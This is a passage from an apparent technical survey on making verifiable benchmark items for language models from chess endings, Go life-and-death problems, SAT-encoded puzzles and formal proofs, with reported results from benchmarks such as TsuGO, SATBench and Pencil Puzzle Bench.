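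6. **Archive everything needed to repeat the check.** That includes the engine version, the network file, the node count, the threads, the memory setting, the tablebase files and the variations for each move.

*LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark in which language models play whole games, reports its engine settings well. It gives the Stockfish version, the search depth (20 plies), the number of threads (one) and the memory (128 megabytes). Stockfish was set to return only one line of analysis, which was enough to score moves but wouldn't be enough to build benchmark items.

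Depth alone is a poor measure of how much work an engine did. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260426-0728* (2026) lists an April 2026 fix for a bug that made Stockfish report too low a final depth. The bug had been rare until a recent change made it affect almost every search that was stopped. Node counts are also easier to reproduce than time limits, because the work an engine does in a given time depends on the machine.

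None of this takes much compute. Acher and Esnault (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, analysed 270 million positions with Stockfish at depth 20 and estimated that this would take about 50 years on one machine, or just under six seconds per position on the hardware of the time. At that speed, a first pass over the 23,000 random positions needed for 1,000 items takes about 37 hours. Spending ten times as long on each of the 1,000 positions that pass adds about 16 hours.

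### Exact solvers also make mistakes

A tablebase is exact only if its program is correct and its files are intact. Hurd and Haworth collected past failures in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations*. The "KNNK bug" affected 7 four-piece tables, 35 five-piece tables and many six-piece tables before anyone noticed. An early queen-and-pawn table was wrong in places because it ignored promotions to pieces other than a queen. Another program produced distances that were sometimes one ply too long.

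A separate checking program helps less if it shares code with the original. Eugene Nalimov's verification program caught errors in some of his tables, but about 80% of its code came from the generator. The team that built large tables for the game of checkers compared them with a completely independent computation and found errors in both sets of results. For four-piece chess endings without pawns, Hurd used a theorem prover to show that every entry follows from the rules of chess, and his results agreed with Nalimov's.

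*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) compares several AI models that separately wrote small game-playing networks and exact solvers to check them. Comparing the number of positions each solver found shows whether they were solving the same problem.

| Game | Positions found | Reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four on a 4×5 board, three in a row wins | 104,399 unfinished positions in all five solvers | None |
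| King and rook against king | 175,168 or 223,944 | The larger count includes illegal checks |
| King and queen against king | 144,508 or 223,944 | The larger count includes illegal checks |
| Othello on a 4×4 board | 53,651, 58,533 or 61,619 | Different rules for counting positions |

The chess counts differ because the larger set includes illegal positions. There are 3,612 ways to place two kings on non-adjacent squares, and 62 squares are then left for the third piece, which makes 223,944 placements. In some of them the lone king is in check on White's turn, which can't happen in a legal game. Garrido Merchán removed those from the larger set and got exactly the smaller counts. The solvers also gave the same longest mates, 16 moves with the rook and 10 with the queen. A benchmark builder writing a solver can first test it against these numbers.

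The Othello solvers agreed that the first player loses, although one gave a margin of eight discs and others gave no margin. In Dots and Boxes, where players draw edges to complete squares, the models disagreed about whether the question gave enough information. One flagged that the position listed the edges drawn but not the score, and reported that 875 of the 4,096 edge patterns could arise with different scores or with a different player to move. Another checked every reachable combination of edges and score and found that every pattern had at least one move that was correct whatever the score. Garrido Merchán did not settle the dispute. The score is irrelevant if the goal is to win as many of the remaining boxes as possible, but it can matter if the goal is to win the game, so an item has to state the goal.

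Agreement between programs is weaker evidence when they have the same author. One of the models wrote both its rook-ending network and its solver so that the lone king could never capture an undefended rook, although chess allows this. An exhaustive check of single moves missed the mistake because both programs made it. It was discovered only when the model played full games.

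## Verifying Go positions: life and death, ko and the edge of the problem

Chess positions get easier to solve as pieces leave the board, but in Go, players keep adding stones, and no stored table covers the late stages of a full-size game. A benchmark builder who wants certain answers therefore has to solve part of the board instead of all of it.

### Life and death in one corner

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, 19 by 19 in the standard game, and try to control more of the board than their opponent. Stones never move. Adjacent stones of one colour form a chain, and the empty intersections next to a chain are its liberties. A player captures a chain by filling its last liberty. Players may not fill the last liberty of their own chain unless the move captures opposing stones.

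Because of these rules, a group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, and filling either one alone is illegal. In a life-and-death problem, or tsumego, the solver must determine whether a threatened group can make two eyes or otherwise avoid capture.

Suppose Black has stones on A2, B2, C2, D2 and D1, in the bottom left corner. Safe white stones surround them, so the group's only liberties are A1, B1 and C1. If Black plays B1, then A1 and C1 become two eyes and the group lives. If White plays B1 first, the group dies. Black can answer at A1, for example, but White then takes the last liberty at C1 and captures the group. B1 is Black's only winning move, because after A1 or C1 White takes B1 and Black can make one eye at most.

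### Why the problem has to be local

The value of a whole Go position depends on the final score, which every group and boundary can affect. Programs can calculate it only on tiny boards. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) solved boards of up to 30 points, including 5×6, where Black wins by 4 with perfect play. Their program takes 16 minutes on six processor threads to prove that Black can win all 25 points on a 5×5 board. The work grows about tenfold for every two or three points added, so they estimate that 6×6 would take about 50 days on a 192-thread machine. The 9×9 board that many beginners use has 81 points, and the standard board has 361.

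A life-and-death problem is much smaller. It has a yes-or-no answer, and the moves that matter usually lie close together.

### Proof-number search

A proof that a group lives has the same structure as a proof of forced mate in chess, except that the defender is the side that needs only one good move per turn. Proof-number search, which Victor Allis introduced, chooses which position to examine next by estimating how much work is left. It attaches two numbers to each position, which Kishimoto (2005) explains in *Correct and Efficient Search Algorithms in the Presence of Repetitions*. The proof number is the smallest number of unexamined positions in which the group must be shown to live to complete the proof. The disproof number is the smallest number in which it must be shown to die to disprove that the group lives.

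- An unexamined position has a proof number and a disproof number of 1.
- A position where the group is safe has 0 and infinity. One where the group is lost has infinity and 0.
- When the defender is to move, the proof number is the lowest among the positions one move away, and the disproof number is the sum of theirs.
- When the attacker is to move, the proof number is the sum and the disproof number is the lowest.

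Suppose Black is defending and can play X or Y. White has three possible replies to X and one to Y, all unexamined. X has a proof number of 3 and Y has 1, so the program looks at the reply to Y first. If that reply captures the group, Y's proof number becomes infinite and the program turns to X.

Allis's method keeps the whole search tree in memory. Ayumu Nagai's depth-first version, df-pn, follows one line until its numbers pass a threshold, which means another line now looks easier. It saves results in a table so that it can resume an abandoned line with little repeated computation.

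Using a table of stored results can cause errors in Go. The same arrangement of stones can arise by two routes, and the rules against repetition may allow a capture on one route and forbid it on the other. A position stored as a win on one route may therefore not be a win on the other. Kishimoto found a way to recheck stored results with little extra computation.

*Search Versus Knowledge for Solving Life and Death Problems in Go* (Kishimoto and Müller, 2005) describes Tsumego Explorer, a solver that uses df-pn. On enclosed problems, where safe stones wall off the area, it outperformed GoTools, which had been the best life-and-death program for 15 years.

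### Proving which area matters

Tsumego Explorer needs a person to mark the area it should search. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games*, removed that step by having the solver work out a relevance zone. This is a set of points that contains everything the defender's win depends on, so the defender still wins if the stones outside it change.

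The solver builds the zone backwards from the end of each line:

1. It stops when the defender's stones are unconditionally alive, meaning that the attacker could not capture them even with unlimited moves in a row. The first zone consists of those stones and the areas they enclose.
2. If the attacker's previous move was outside the zone, it made no difference, and no other move outside the zone would have either. The solver then has to try only the attacker's moves inside it.
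3. The zone for the earlier position combines the zones from all the lines examined. The solver enlarges it where necessary, so that outside stones can't change which moves inside are legal or what they capture.

In one example on a small board, this leaves the attacker only two moves to try.

Shih and his coauthors tested the solver on 106 problems from Cho Chikun's *Life and Death Dictionary*, allowing five minutes for each. It solved 68, while Tsumego Explorer solved 11. Shih, Wu and colleagues report in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (2025) that a better way of reusing solved patterns later raised the total to 83.

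Similar solvers have made progress on 7×7 Killall-Go, in which Black starts with two stones and has to capture every white stone. Nobody had published a proof for the whole game when *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (2023) appeared. That paper's solver settled 16 three-move openings, and its solution trees, which serve as certificates, are public according to *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025). Kharma and Schintke's small-board proofs don't come with certificates, but the two have released their solver so that others can repeat the runs.

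### Why KataGo's verdict is not a proof

KataGo's neural network directs its search towards promising moves, but a proof also has to deal with the replies that look bad.

Networks can be confidently wrong about rare shapes. In one of Cho's problems, Black lives by letting White capture several stones and then capturing White's stones in the space left behind. Shih and colleagues (2025) found that their network, trained on life-and-death problems, rated a position in this line 0.99 for White on a scale from −1 to 1, even though Black was winning. The search eventually overcame the mistake, but an engine that stopped early could have reported the wrong result.

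KataGo also plays to win the whole game, so it may give up a group it could have saved. Adding a record of proven wins and losses to a strong Go program isn't enough to make it good at proving results. When Shih and colleagues did this in 2021 with ELF OpenGo, another strong program, it solved none of the 106 problems. Adding relevance zones raised the total to 36, and reaching 68 also required a network trained to prefer quick wins.

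A network can still help an exact solver by ranking the moves to try, as Kharma and Schintke do with a small learned model. A poor ranking makes the search take longer but doesn't change the answer.

### Cutting a problem out of a game record

A builder can combine these tools to extract life-and-death items from recorded games.

1. **Find a group whose status changed.** KataGo can forecast which player will own each point at the end of the game. Run it through the record and flag any group whose forecast owner switches within a few plies. The position just before the switch is the candidate. KataGo is only finding candidates here, so its mistakes do little harm.

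2. **Fix the region and the outside liberties.** Kishimoto's definition of an enclosed problem specifies the defender and attacker, the crucial stones whose fate is in question, the region where the players may move, the attacker's safe stones around it, and who moves first. In real games the surrounding stones are often not safe. The builder can widen the region to include the weak ones, or replace them with a solid wall and accept that the position is no longer exactly the one from the game. The group's liberties outside the region also matter. In the corner example, extra liberties would not give Black a second eye, but White would need more moves to complete the capture. If one of White's surrounding chains was short of liberties, Black might capture it first.

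3. **Solve the position with each side moving first.** If the defender lives by moving first and dies by moving second, the position can become an item. If the result is the same either way, the group is already alive or dead and there is no key move to find. A group that lives only when its owner moves second points to a bug, because the owner could have passed.

4. **Solve it again after every legal first move in the region.** This gives the full answer key. The builder needs a solver that can prove death as well as life. The relevance-zone solver recognises only unconditional life, so when it finds no proof for a move, the group may still survive in another way.

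5. **Test the stones outside.** If the relevance zone for the winning move fits inside the region, nothing beyond the region can spoil the win. For the moves that should fail, widen the region by a line or two, restore the stones from the game, add a few defending stones nearby, and solve again each time. If any answer changes, enlarge the region or drop the item. These trials are weaker than a proof, since they cover only the arrangements the builder thought of.

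A hand-drawn region can easily be too small. In one of Cho's problems, Black starts with only three stones, but the region has to include space well away from them or the intended solution may not work. In another, the solver's zone included areas that the book's diagrams didn't show. A large region is safer but slows the search.

### Ko, seki and rule sets

A ko is a shape in which the players could capture single stones from each other forever. The rules prevent this by forbidding immediate recapture, so before recapturing, a player makes a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. Whether the group lives can then depend on who has more threats, and those threats are outside the region.

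An exact solver can hide this dependence. Under Kishimoto's definition, no move may repeat an earlier position with the same player to move, and the players can only move inside the region or pass. Every ko then has a definite result, but that result holds only if neither player has a threat elsewhere. A benchmark builder can find the affected positions by solving each one twice, first letting the defender win every ko and then letting the attacker win every ko. If the answers differ, the position depends on ko.

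The usual remedy is to drop such items. Shih and his coauthors chose 106 problems that can all be solved without ko. The alternative is to state in the instruction how many ko threats each player has, but this makes the item longer and tests something else as well.

In a seki, opposing groups share liberties, and whichever player tries to capture first loses their own stones. Both groups therefore stay on the board, even though the defender may not have two eyes. In *Solving 7x7 Killall-Go with Seki Database*, Tsai, Wei and colleagues (2024) identify seki with two searches, one for each player moving first. The first move cannot be a pass, and the position is a seki if each player loses by starting. They stored 254,342 seki patterns in a table. Their solver could not finish one Killall-Go opening in a day without the table, but took 482 seconds with it.

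Kishimoto counts seki as a win for the defender, which seems the natural choice for a test. The instruction should then ask the model to save the stones from capture, because "make two eyes" would exclude seki as a correct answer.

The rule set can also change the answer. With perfect play on a 4×7 board, Black wins by 28 points under an earlier solver's rules, but by 12 under positional superko, which forbids recreating any earlier arrangement of the board. Kharma and Schintke traced the difference to a ko near the end of the game. In the line they examined, White captures a stone and superko forbids Black from recapturing. Both players pass, so the game ends with White's group still on the board. Under the earlier rules, a pass lifts the ban and two passes don't end the game at that point, so Black recaptures and kills the group.

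Superko also depends on the history of the game, which a diagram of stones leaves out. Each item should include its rule set and a note that no ko ban is in force at the start. It is safer still to keep only items whose answers are the same under all common rule sets.

### TsuGO

*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in August, tests language models on 1,500 life-and-death problems. The problems come from public and classical collections, including the fourteenth-century Chinese book *Xuanxuan Qijing*, not from game records, so models may have encountered some of them in training.

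They admitted a problem if it met three criteria:

- **Locality.** The relevant stones occupy a bounded region.
- **First-move determinacy.** There is one correct first move or a finite list of them, and none depends on ko.
- **Verifiability.** Experts have checked the solution, and a Go engine has cross-checked it.

The last criterion is weaker than a proof. Five amateurs, including one beginner, reviewed 300 of the problems with help from KataGo. They spent about 60 hours, or about 12 minutes per problem, though some of the hard solutions run to dozens of moves.

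Even a respected book can have an incomplete answer key. In their 2025 study, Shih and colleagues found answers to two of Cho's problems that differ from the book's. In one, the solver's move saves the group but secures less territory, and the book counts it as a failure. In the other, the book gives one correct first move, but the solver proved that another also works. TsuGO's sources include a *Go Life-and-Death Dictionary*, which is probably the same book, so the enclosed problems in TsuGO would be worth checking with an exact solver.

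TsuGO has four difficulty tiers. Among amateurs, kyu ranks count down as players improve, and dan ranks then count up.

| Tier | Approximate human level | Average solution depth | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 15 to 11 kyu | 2.8 | 7 |
| Intermediate | 7 to 6 kyu | 5.7 | 11 |
| Medium | 3 kyu and above | 6.6 | 15 |
| Hard | 5 to 6 dan | 11.9 | 37 |

The main test uses 200 problems each from the easy, medium and hard tiers. Models receive the board as coordinates, a grid, an image or a combination of these. In one version they choose from four first moves, and in the other they find the move themselves. The wrong options are mostly moves near the right answer that KataGo or a simpler search program considered. The table gives the percentage of correct first moves for some of the systems tested.

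| System | Easy, four moves | Medium, four moves | Hard, four moves | Easy, open | Medium, open | Hard, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0 | 40.0 | 33.0 | 65.0 | 21.0 | 19.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.0 | 28.4 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 24.0 | 32.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 31.0 | 23.0 | 28.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| KataGo, 200 visits | 97.0 | 75.0 | 58.0 | 49.0 | 46.0 | 43.0 |
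| Search without a network | 33.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Guessing among four moves scores about 25%. On medium items, every language model except Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 22% and 29%, so those results are weak evidence of differences between the models. The open version, which offers no choices, separates them better. On hard items, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro with four choices, but Gemini scored more than four times as high as Kimi in the open version.

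Most results in the table support Bai and colleagues' conclusion that even the best language models are far behind KataGo, but Gemini 3.1 Pro beat KataGo on easy open items, by 65% to 49%. KataGo scored 97% on easy items when it had to choose from the four moves, so it evidently handles most of these positions well. When it could play anywhere on the board, it may have preferred a large move elsewhere. KataGo scored 58% on hard four-choice items, so a search this short may not be reliable enough for making answer keys.

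The test included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it doesn't show how well the best language models can do. The scoring rule is also unclear, because the paper's formula counts only the reference move as correct, while its appendix also counts any verified equivalent. One easy item has two correct first moves, P15 and N14, so in the open version the choice of rule can change a model's score.

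### Measuring how models search

Bai and colleagues also wanted to measure how well a model directs its reasoning. Their search-efficiency score, SearchE, is

100 × [0.5(1 − W) + 0.3F + 0.2(1 − R)]

W is the share of the model's analysis spent on wrong first moves. F is 1 if the model examines the correct first move before any other, and 0 otherwise. R measures how late the correct first move appears. It is the number of first moves examined before the correct one, divided by the total number examined, or 1 if the correct move never appears.

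Suppose a model considers four first moves, examines the correct move second, and spends 40% of its analysis on it. It scores 35. If it had examined that move first, with the same share of analysis, it would have scored 70.

A model that works through four shuffled options in order, giving each the same attention, would average 32.5. Every language model except Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 30 and 35 on the medium and hard four-choice items, so by this measure they directed their analysis about as well as that baseline.

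SearchE correlates with accuracy at 0.91, and Bai and colleagues treat this as evidence that it measures something useful. Some of the correlation is built in, though, because a model that settles on the correct move will usually spend more of its analysis on that move.

The score also depends on a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which converts each written answer into a tree of moves and verdicts. A program then calculates W, F and R from the tree. Two experts checked 300 of these trees and accepted 98% of the lists of first moves but only 93% of the verdicts on whether a line succeeded or failed.

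For some proprietary models, including Gemini, the parser had only a summary of the reasoning. A summary may leave out lines that the model tried and abandoned, which would raise the model's score. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 47.3 on easy four-choice items is therefore not directly comparable with the 39.9 for Kimi K2.5, whose full reasoning was available.

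## Using SAT solvers to make and check items

A SAT solver handles any problem that a builder can write as a logical formula, which includes most pencil-and-paper puzzles, while tablebases and life-and-death solvers each handle one game. It can also produce evidence for its answer, even when no solution exists.

### Formulas, solutions and refutations

SAT solvers usually take a propositional formula as a list of clauses, all of which have to hold at once. Each clause joins true-or-false variables or their negations with "or". This formula has three:

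- a or b
- not-a or b
- not-b or c

A satisfying assignment sets each variable to true or false so that every clause is true. A SAT solver either finds such an assignment or proves that none exists, so it counts as an exact solver whenever it finishes.

A satisfying assignment is enough to certify a yes answer, but a no answer needs a refutation, which most modern solvers can write in a format called DRAT. The solver logs the new clauses it derives, and a separate, much simpler program checks the log. The checker tests each new clause by assuming it is false and following the forced consequences. If they lead to a contradiction, the clause is sound and the checker adds it to its list of clauses. The refutation is complete when the log reaches the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. DRAT also permits some clauses that don't follow from the formula, as long as adding them can't make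 a solvable formula unsolvable.

Refutations of hard formulas can take up gigabytes, but a formula small enough to fit in a prompt usually has a short refutation. A builder can store it with the item.

### Testing for a single solution

In the example, b has to be true, because if it were false, the first clause would require a to be true and the second would require a to be false. The third clause then makes c true. Either value of a satisfies all three clauses, so the formula has two solutions. Adding a fourth clause, "not-a or not-c", rules out the solution where a is true and leaves a false, b true, c true.

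Larger formulas need a mechanical test:

1. Run the solver and record the assignment it finds.
2. Write a blocking clause that reverses every value in the assignment. Here it is "a or not-b or not-c", which is false for that assignment and true for every other.
3. Add the blocking clause and run the solver again. If the formula is now unsatisfiable, the first solution was the only one.

The refutation from the second run is a certificate of uniqueness, and here it has two lines. The first is the clause "b", which the checker accepts for the reason given above. The second is the empty clause, which the checker accepts because, with b true, the third clause gives c, the fourth gives not-a, and the blocking clause then fails.

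If the second run finds another solution, the builder can either drop the item or block that solution too and run the solver again. Listing all k solutions takes k + 1 runs and produces a complete answer key.

Counting clauses and variables rules out many candidates before any of this, because a formula with exactly one solution has at least as many clauses as variables. Changing any single variable in that solution must make some clause false, so that variable alone was making the clause true. A clause can depend on only one variable in this way, so each variable needs its own clause.

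The blocking clause should cover only the variables that appear in the answer. Puzzle formulas often contain helper variables, for example to count shaded cells, and two solutions that differ only in these variables give the reader the same answer. The test also has to match the question. The three-clause formula has two solutions, but b has the same value in both, so "What is the value of b?" has one right answer.

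### Minesweeper positions

Most Minesweeper items are questions of this second kind. The player opens cells on a grid that hides mines, and each opened cell shows how many of its neighbours, including diagonal ones, contain a mine. Opening a cell that contains a mine loses the game. If a record contains the mine layout and the player's clicks, replaying some of the clicks gives a position.

In *A Phase Transition in Minesweeper*, Dempsey and Guinn (2020) turn a position into a formula. Each covered cell next to a number gets a variable that is true if the cell holds a mine, and each number becomes a few clauses. A 1 that touches only two covered cells, x and y, becomes "x or y" and "not-x or not-y". To test a cell, their program first assumes that it holds a mine. If the formula then has no solution, the cell is safe. Otherwise the program assumes instead that the cell is empty, and if the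 formula then has no solution, the cell must hold a mine.

Suppose a board is five cells wide, the top row is still covered, and the player has opened everything below it:

| A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If C held a mine, the second 1 would rule out mines at A and B. But the first 1 touches only A and B, so one of them must hold a mine. The formula with a mine at C therefore has no solution, and C is safe. The other four cells are undecided because only two layouts fit all five numbers, one with mines at A and D and the other with mines at B and E.

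If the task is to find a safe cell, the item therefore has one right answer, even though the position has two solutions. The player still can't finish without guessing, because C will show a 1 in either case. *Complexity of Planar Graph Orientation Consistency, Promise-Inference, and Uniqueness* (2024) defines a Minesweeper position as solvable if the player can open all the remaining safe cells in an order that makes each one provably safe before it is opened. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the complexity of games, reports an argument that whether a position is solvable in this sense is the natural question to ask about Minesweeper. This position has a provably safe cell but is not solvable, so the instruction has to specify whether the task is to find a safe cell or to decide whether the position is solvable.

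A builder working from recorded games should ignore what the player did next, because players guess, and a cell that turned out to be empty may not have been provably safe. Flags can also be wrong, so the formula should treat a flagged cell as unknown.

Dempsey and Guinn's formula uses only the numbers on the board, so any cell it proves safe is safe. But the usual game also displays the number of mines left, which sometimes shows whether a cell is safe when the numbers on the board don't. If an item mentions this count, the formula has to include it, or the answer key may be incomplete.

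Some positions have no certain answer. Dempsey and Guinn's program played 300 generated games at each of several mine densities, on three sizes of board. The share of mines it could locate by logic fell almost to zero as the density rose from about 20% to 30%. The classic expert board has 99 mines in 480 cells, or 21%, so expert games should still supply usable positions, though many will offer only guesses. The comparison is rough because their boards wrap around at the edges.

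Other positions have several right answers, and the key should list them all. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) tested people and three AI models on puzzles with three to eight correct answers each. The Minesweeper puzzles asked for any cell that was certain to be a mine or to be safe. The study measured how evenly correct responses were spread across the possible answers, from 0 (always the same one) to 1 (all equally common). On Minesweeper, people scored 0.93, Claude Opus 4.8 0.54, Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.33 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.21. On Sudoku puzzles that asked for one legal placement, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.02. If the key to such a puzzle listed only one valid placement, the model would be marked right nearly every time or almost never, depending on whether that was the placement it usually gave.

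### Hex and games with an opponent

Minesweeper has no opponent, but in a two-player game, any sequence of moves in which White cooperates would satisfy a plain formula for "Black wins in five moves". The builder therefore needs a quantified formula, which specifies for each variable whether one suitable value is enough or every value has to work.

The difference shows up in Hex, where two players take turns claiming cells on a board of hexagons and Black wins by connecting two opposite sides. Suppose Black needs just one of two empty cells, x and y, to complete the connection, and it is White's turn. Black wins, because whichever cell White takes, Black takes the other. The quantified formula "for every White move there is a Black reply that differs from it" is therefore true, but reversing the order gives "there is a Black move that differs from every White move", which is false. A longer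 game alternates between "for every" and "there is" once per ply, and the work of solving the formula grows quickly with each alternation.

*Implicit State and Goals in QBF Encodings for Positional Games* (Shaik, Mayer-Eichberger and colleagues, 2023) tests ways of writing such formulas, partly on 23 instances made from the records of a recent championship on the full 19×19 board.

- **Fifteen unsatisfiable instances.** The championship players resigned long before either side had connected. Shaik and colleagues encoded these games with limits of 11 to 17 plies, counting both players' moves. None of the games could end that soon, so every instance was unsatisfiable. They then removed cells that could not matter within the limit, and discarded games in which no empty cells remained.
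- **Eight satisfiable instances.** They used Wolve, a specialised Hex program, to play the resigned games to the end. It could finish only a few. From each final won position they went back 9 to 17 plies, then wrote one instance with exactly that limit and another with two extra plies.

"Unsatisfiable" here means only that Black can't force a connection within the move limit. Black may still have a winning position, so using the label to answer "Can Black win?" would make some answer keys wrong. The question has to include the limit, for example "Can Black force a connection within 11 moves, counting both players' moves?"

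The discarded games would have made poor items anyway. Black was too far from connecting for any choice of moves to matter, so a model could answer "no" by counting cells. One weakness of the eight satisfiable instances is that the last moves before each position may be Wolve's rather than the champions'. The instances are also not independent, because one position can supply two of them.

The best encoding solved 11 of the 15 unsatisfiable instances and 5 of the 8 satisfiable ones within three hours each. It also solved all 40 instances built from Piet Hein's composed Hex puzzles, which use boards of at most 7×7. Shaik and colleagues acknowledge that specialised Hex programs are much faster. Quantified formulas are therefore most useful for short tactical questions in games that have no specialised solver.

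The blocking-clause test can also check whether only one first move wins. The builder forbids the winning move that the solver found and runs the solver again. If the formula becomes false, no other first move wins within the limit, although another might win more slowly.

### Positions from solver runs

A SAT solver's run can also serve as a recorded game, where each position is the formula plus the values set so far. A builder can cut the log at any point, add the current values as one-variable clauses, and run a solver again to check whether the position can still be completed. The result comes with a certificate whether the answer is yes or no.

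Many of these positions are dead ends. If a solver begins the four-clause example by setting a to true, the second clause forces b, the third forces c and the fourth forbids c, so the solver has to go back and set a to false. A solver that tries false first never reaches this dead end. The positions in a log therefore depend on the order in which one program tries values. They lack the realism of positions from human games, and there are no human results to show how hard they are.

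Solvers often rewrite a formula before they start, so the variables in the log may not match the original. A long run also passes through thousands of positions that share one formula, so a test should use only one of them. A question about which value is forced next may be answerable by reading a single clause.

Partial assignments can serve as positions. With random formulas, there is little reason to take them from a log, since setting a few variables at random gives much the same thing. Logs would be more interesting for formulas from real scheduling or chip-design problems, but those formulas are often far too large for a prompt.

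### SATBench

The best-known test that gives SAT problems to language models doesn't use records at all. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*, generated formulas at random and had GPT-4o turn each one into a story. One formula becomes a puzzle about musicians:

- Carol performs rock.
- Either Bob does not perform jazz, or Alice does.
- Alice does not perform jazz.
- Either Carol does not perform rock, or Bob performs jazz.

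The model has to determine whether all the conditions can hold together. They can't, because Carol's rock performance requires Bob to play jazz, which requires Alice to play jazz too.

The solver guarantees the answer to the formula, but the tested model is given a story, which may not match the formula. To catch mismatches, Wei and colleagues had a language model translate each story back into a formula, ran a solver on the result, and dropped any puzzle whose answer had changed. They also reviewed 100 examples by hand and rated the translation of the conditions 97% accurate. In one failure, the formula required a character to have project 1 if they had project 0, but the story required it if they did *not* have project 0. Benchmark builders could avoid such errors by using fixed sentence templates, though the stories would be duller.

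The benchmark has 2,100 puzzles. "Easy" ones have 4 to 19 clauses, "medium" ones 20 to 30 and "hard" ones 31 to 50, although clause count is only a rough guide to difficulty. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models tested in 2025.

| Model | Hard, satisfiable | Hard, unsatisfiable | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 91.1 | 65.0 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4 | 83.6 | 87.5 |
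| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.5 | 42.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 18.9 | 58.2 |

These models are several generations old, so we can't infer much about current models from their scores, but their pattern of errors is still instructive. GPT-4o called about 81% of the hard puzzles satisfiable whether they were or not, so its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. On a benchmark of only satisfiable puzzles, it would have scored about 81%.

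Correct answers also weren't always supported by correct reasoning. On a set of satisfiable puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the correct label 83.0% of the time, but GPT-4o, the judge, found a valid assignment in its response in only 46.1% of cases. People confirmed 93% of the judge's verdicts. Satisfiable puzzles don't need a judge, because a short program can check the assignment if the instructions require a fixed format. A model that only guesses "satisfiable" then gets no credit.

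That program has to accept any valid assignment. SATBench formulas average 35.8 variables and 20.6 clauses, so by the counting rule above, a typical satisfiable formula has more than one solution.

### Pencil Puzzle Bench

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) instead collects 62,231 puzzles composed by at least 814 people from puzz.link, a Japanese puzzle community. The puzzles cover 94 types, including Sudoku and many less familiar ones that involve shading cells or drawing loops. A SAT-based solver confirmed that each puzzle has exactly one solution.

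The test uses 300 puzzles, 15 from each of 20 types. For each type, Waugh picked five puzzles with short solutions, five with medium-length solutions and five with long ones. In one version of the test, the model receives the board as text and returns a complete list of moves. In the other, it makes moves one at a time and can use a program to check whether the board breaks any rule.

Approximate Labs' *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026), the announcement from March, gives these results for the leading models:

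| Model | One answer, 300 puzzles | With rule checks, 84 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, maximum effort | 27.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 33.3% |

The columns use different sets of puzzles. On the 84 puzzles alone, GPT-5.2 solved 20.2% in a single answer, so the rule checks nearly tripled its score. About half of the 300 puzzles were not solved by any model. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so that share is probably smaller now.

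The single-answer scores also partly reflect server failures. At maximum effort, 35% of GPT-5.2's requests failed before returning anything, apparently because of a time limit, and Waugh counted them as unsolved. About 42% of the answers that arrived were correct, but that figure may overstate the model's ability, since the failed requests were probably for harder puzzles. Each model had only one attempt at each puzzle, and there is no human score for comparison.

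Waugh also converted every solution into a sequence of moves, which makes the collection a better source of partly solved positions than a solver's log. When a puzzle has only one solution, a partly filled board can be completed if and only if everything on it matches that solution, so one stored solution is enough to check every partial board. The rule checker isn't enough by itself, because a wrong digit in a Sudoku may not conflict with anything for the next twenty moves, and a board that breaks no rule can still be impossible to complete. Because the solver works from the rules, a benchmark builder can also change them and solve the puzzle again.

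Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to a model's written reasoning on 21 types of generated grid puzzle. They check a claim such as "there is already a 4 in column 5" against the board so far, and a claim such as "this cell is 9" against the full solution. This can locate the first mistake in a long argument, but language models have to extract the claims from the text, which introduces errors that the solver can't detect.

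### Which of these tests use real records

Only the Hex study started from recorded games.

| Source | Where the positions come from |
|---|---|
| Shaik and colleagues, unsatisfiable championship instances | Games between leading human players, at resignation |
| Shaik and colleagues, satisfiable championship instances | The same kind of games, finished by a program |
| Shaik and colleagues, small boards | Composed puzzles |
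| Waugh | Composed puzzles |
| Wang and colleagues | Puzzles made for the study |
| Dempsey and Guinn | Generated boards, played by a program |
| Wei and colleagues | Random formulas |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Generated puzzles |

The Hex instances were made to test solvers, not language models. Generated puzzles are also common in the wider field. *SAT-RL* (2026) lists several other logic benchmarks with exact checking and describes them as programmatically generated. Builders use generators because they supply as many new instances as needed, at any size, without a search through archives. The Minesweeper method would work on recorded games with the same formulas, but the builder would first have to find an archive that stores the mine layouts and every click.

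## Taking test items from formal proofs

Proof libraries resemble game archives much more closely than the SAT benchmarks do. People wrote most of the proofs, the main libraries are public, and a computer can replay every step. The writers use a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. Isabelle and Mizar are long-established proof assistants, and most recent benchmarks use Lean.

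### A short proof in Lean

This theorem states that if a natural number n is greater than 3, then n equals 2 or n is greater than 0:

```
theorem two_or_positive (n : Nat) (h : 3 < n) : n = 2 ∨ 0 < n := by
  right
  omega
```

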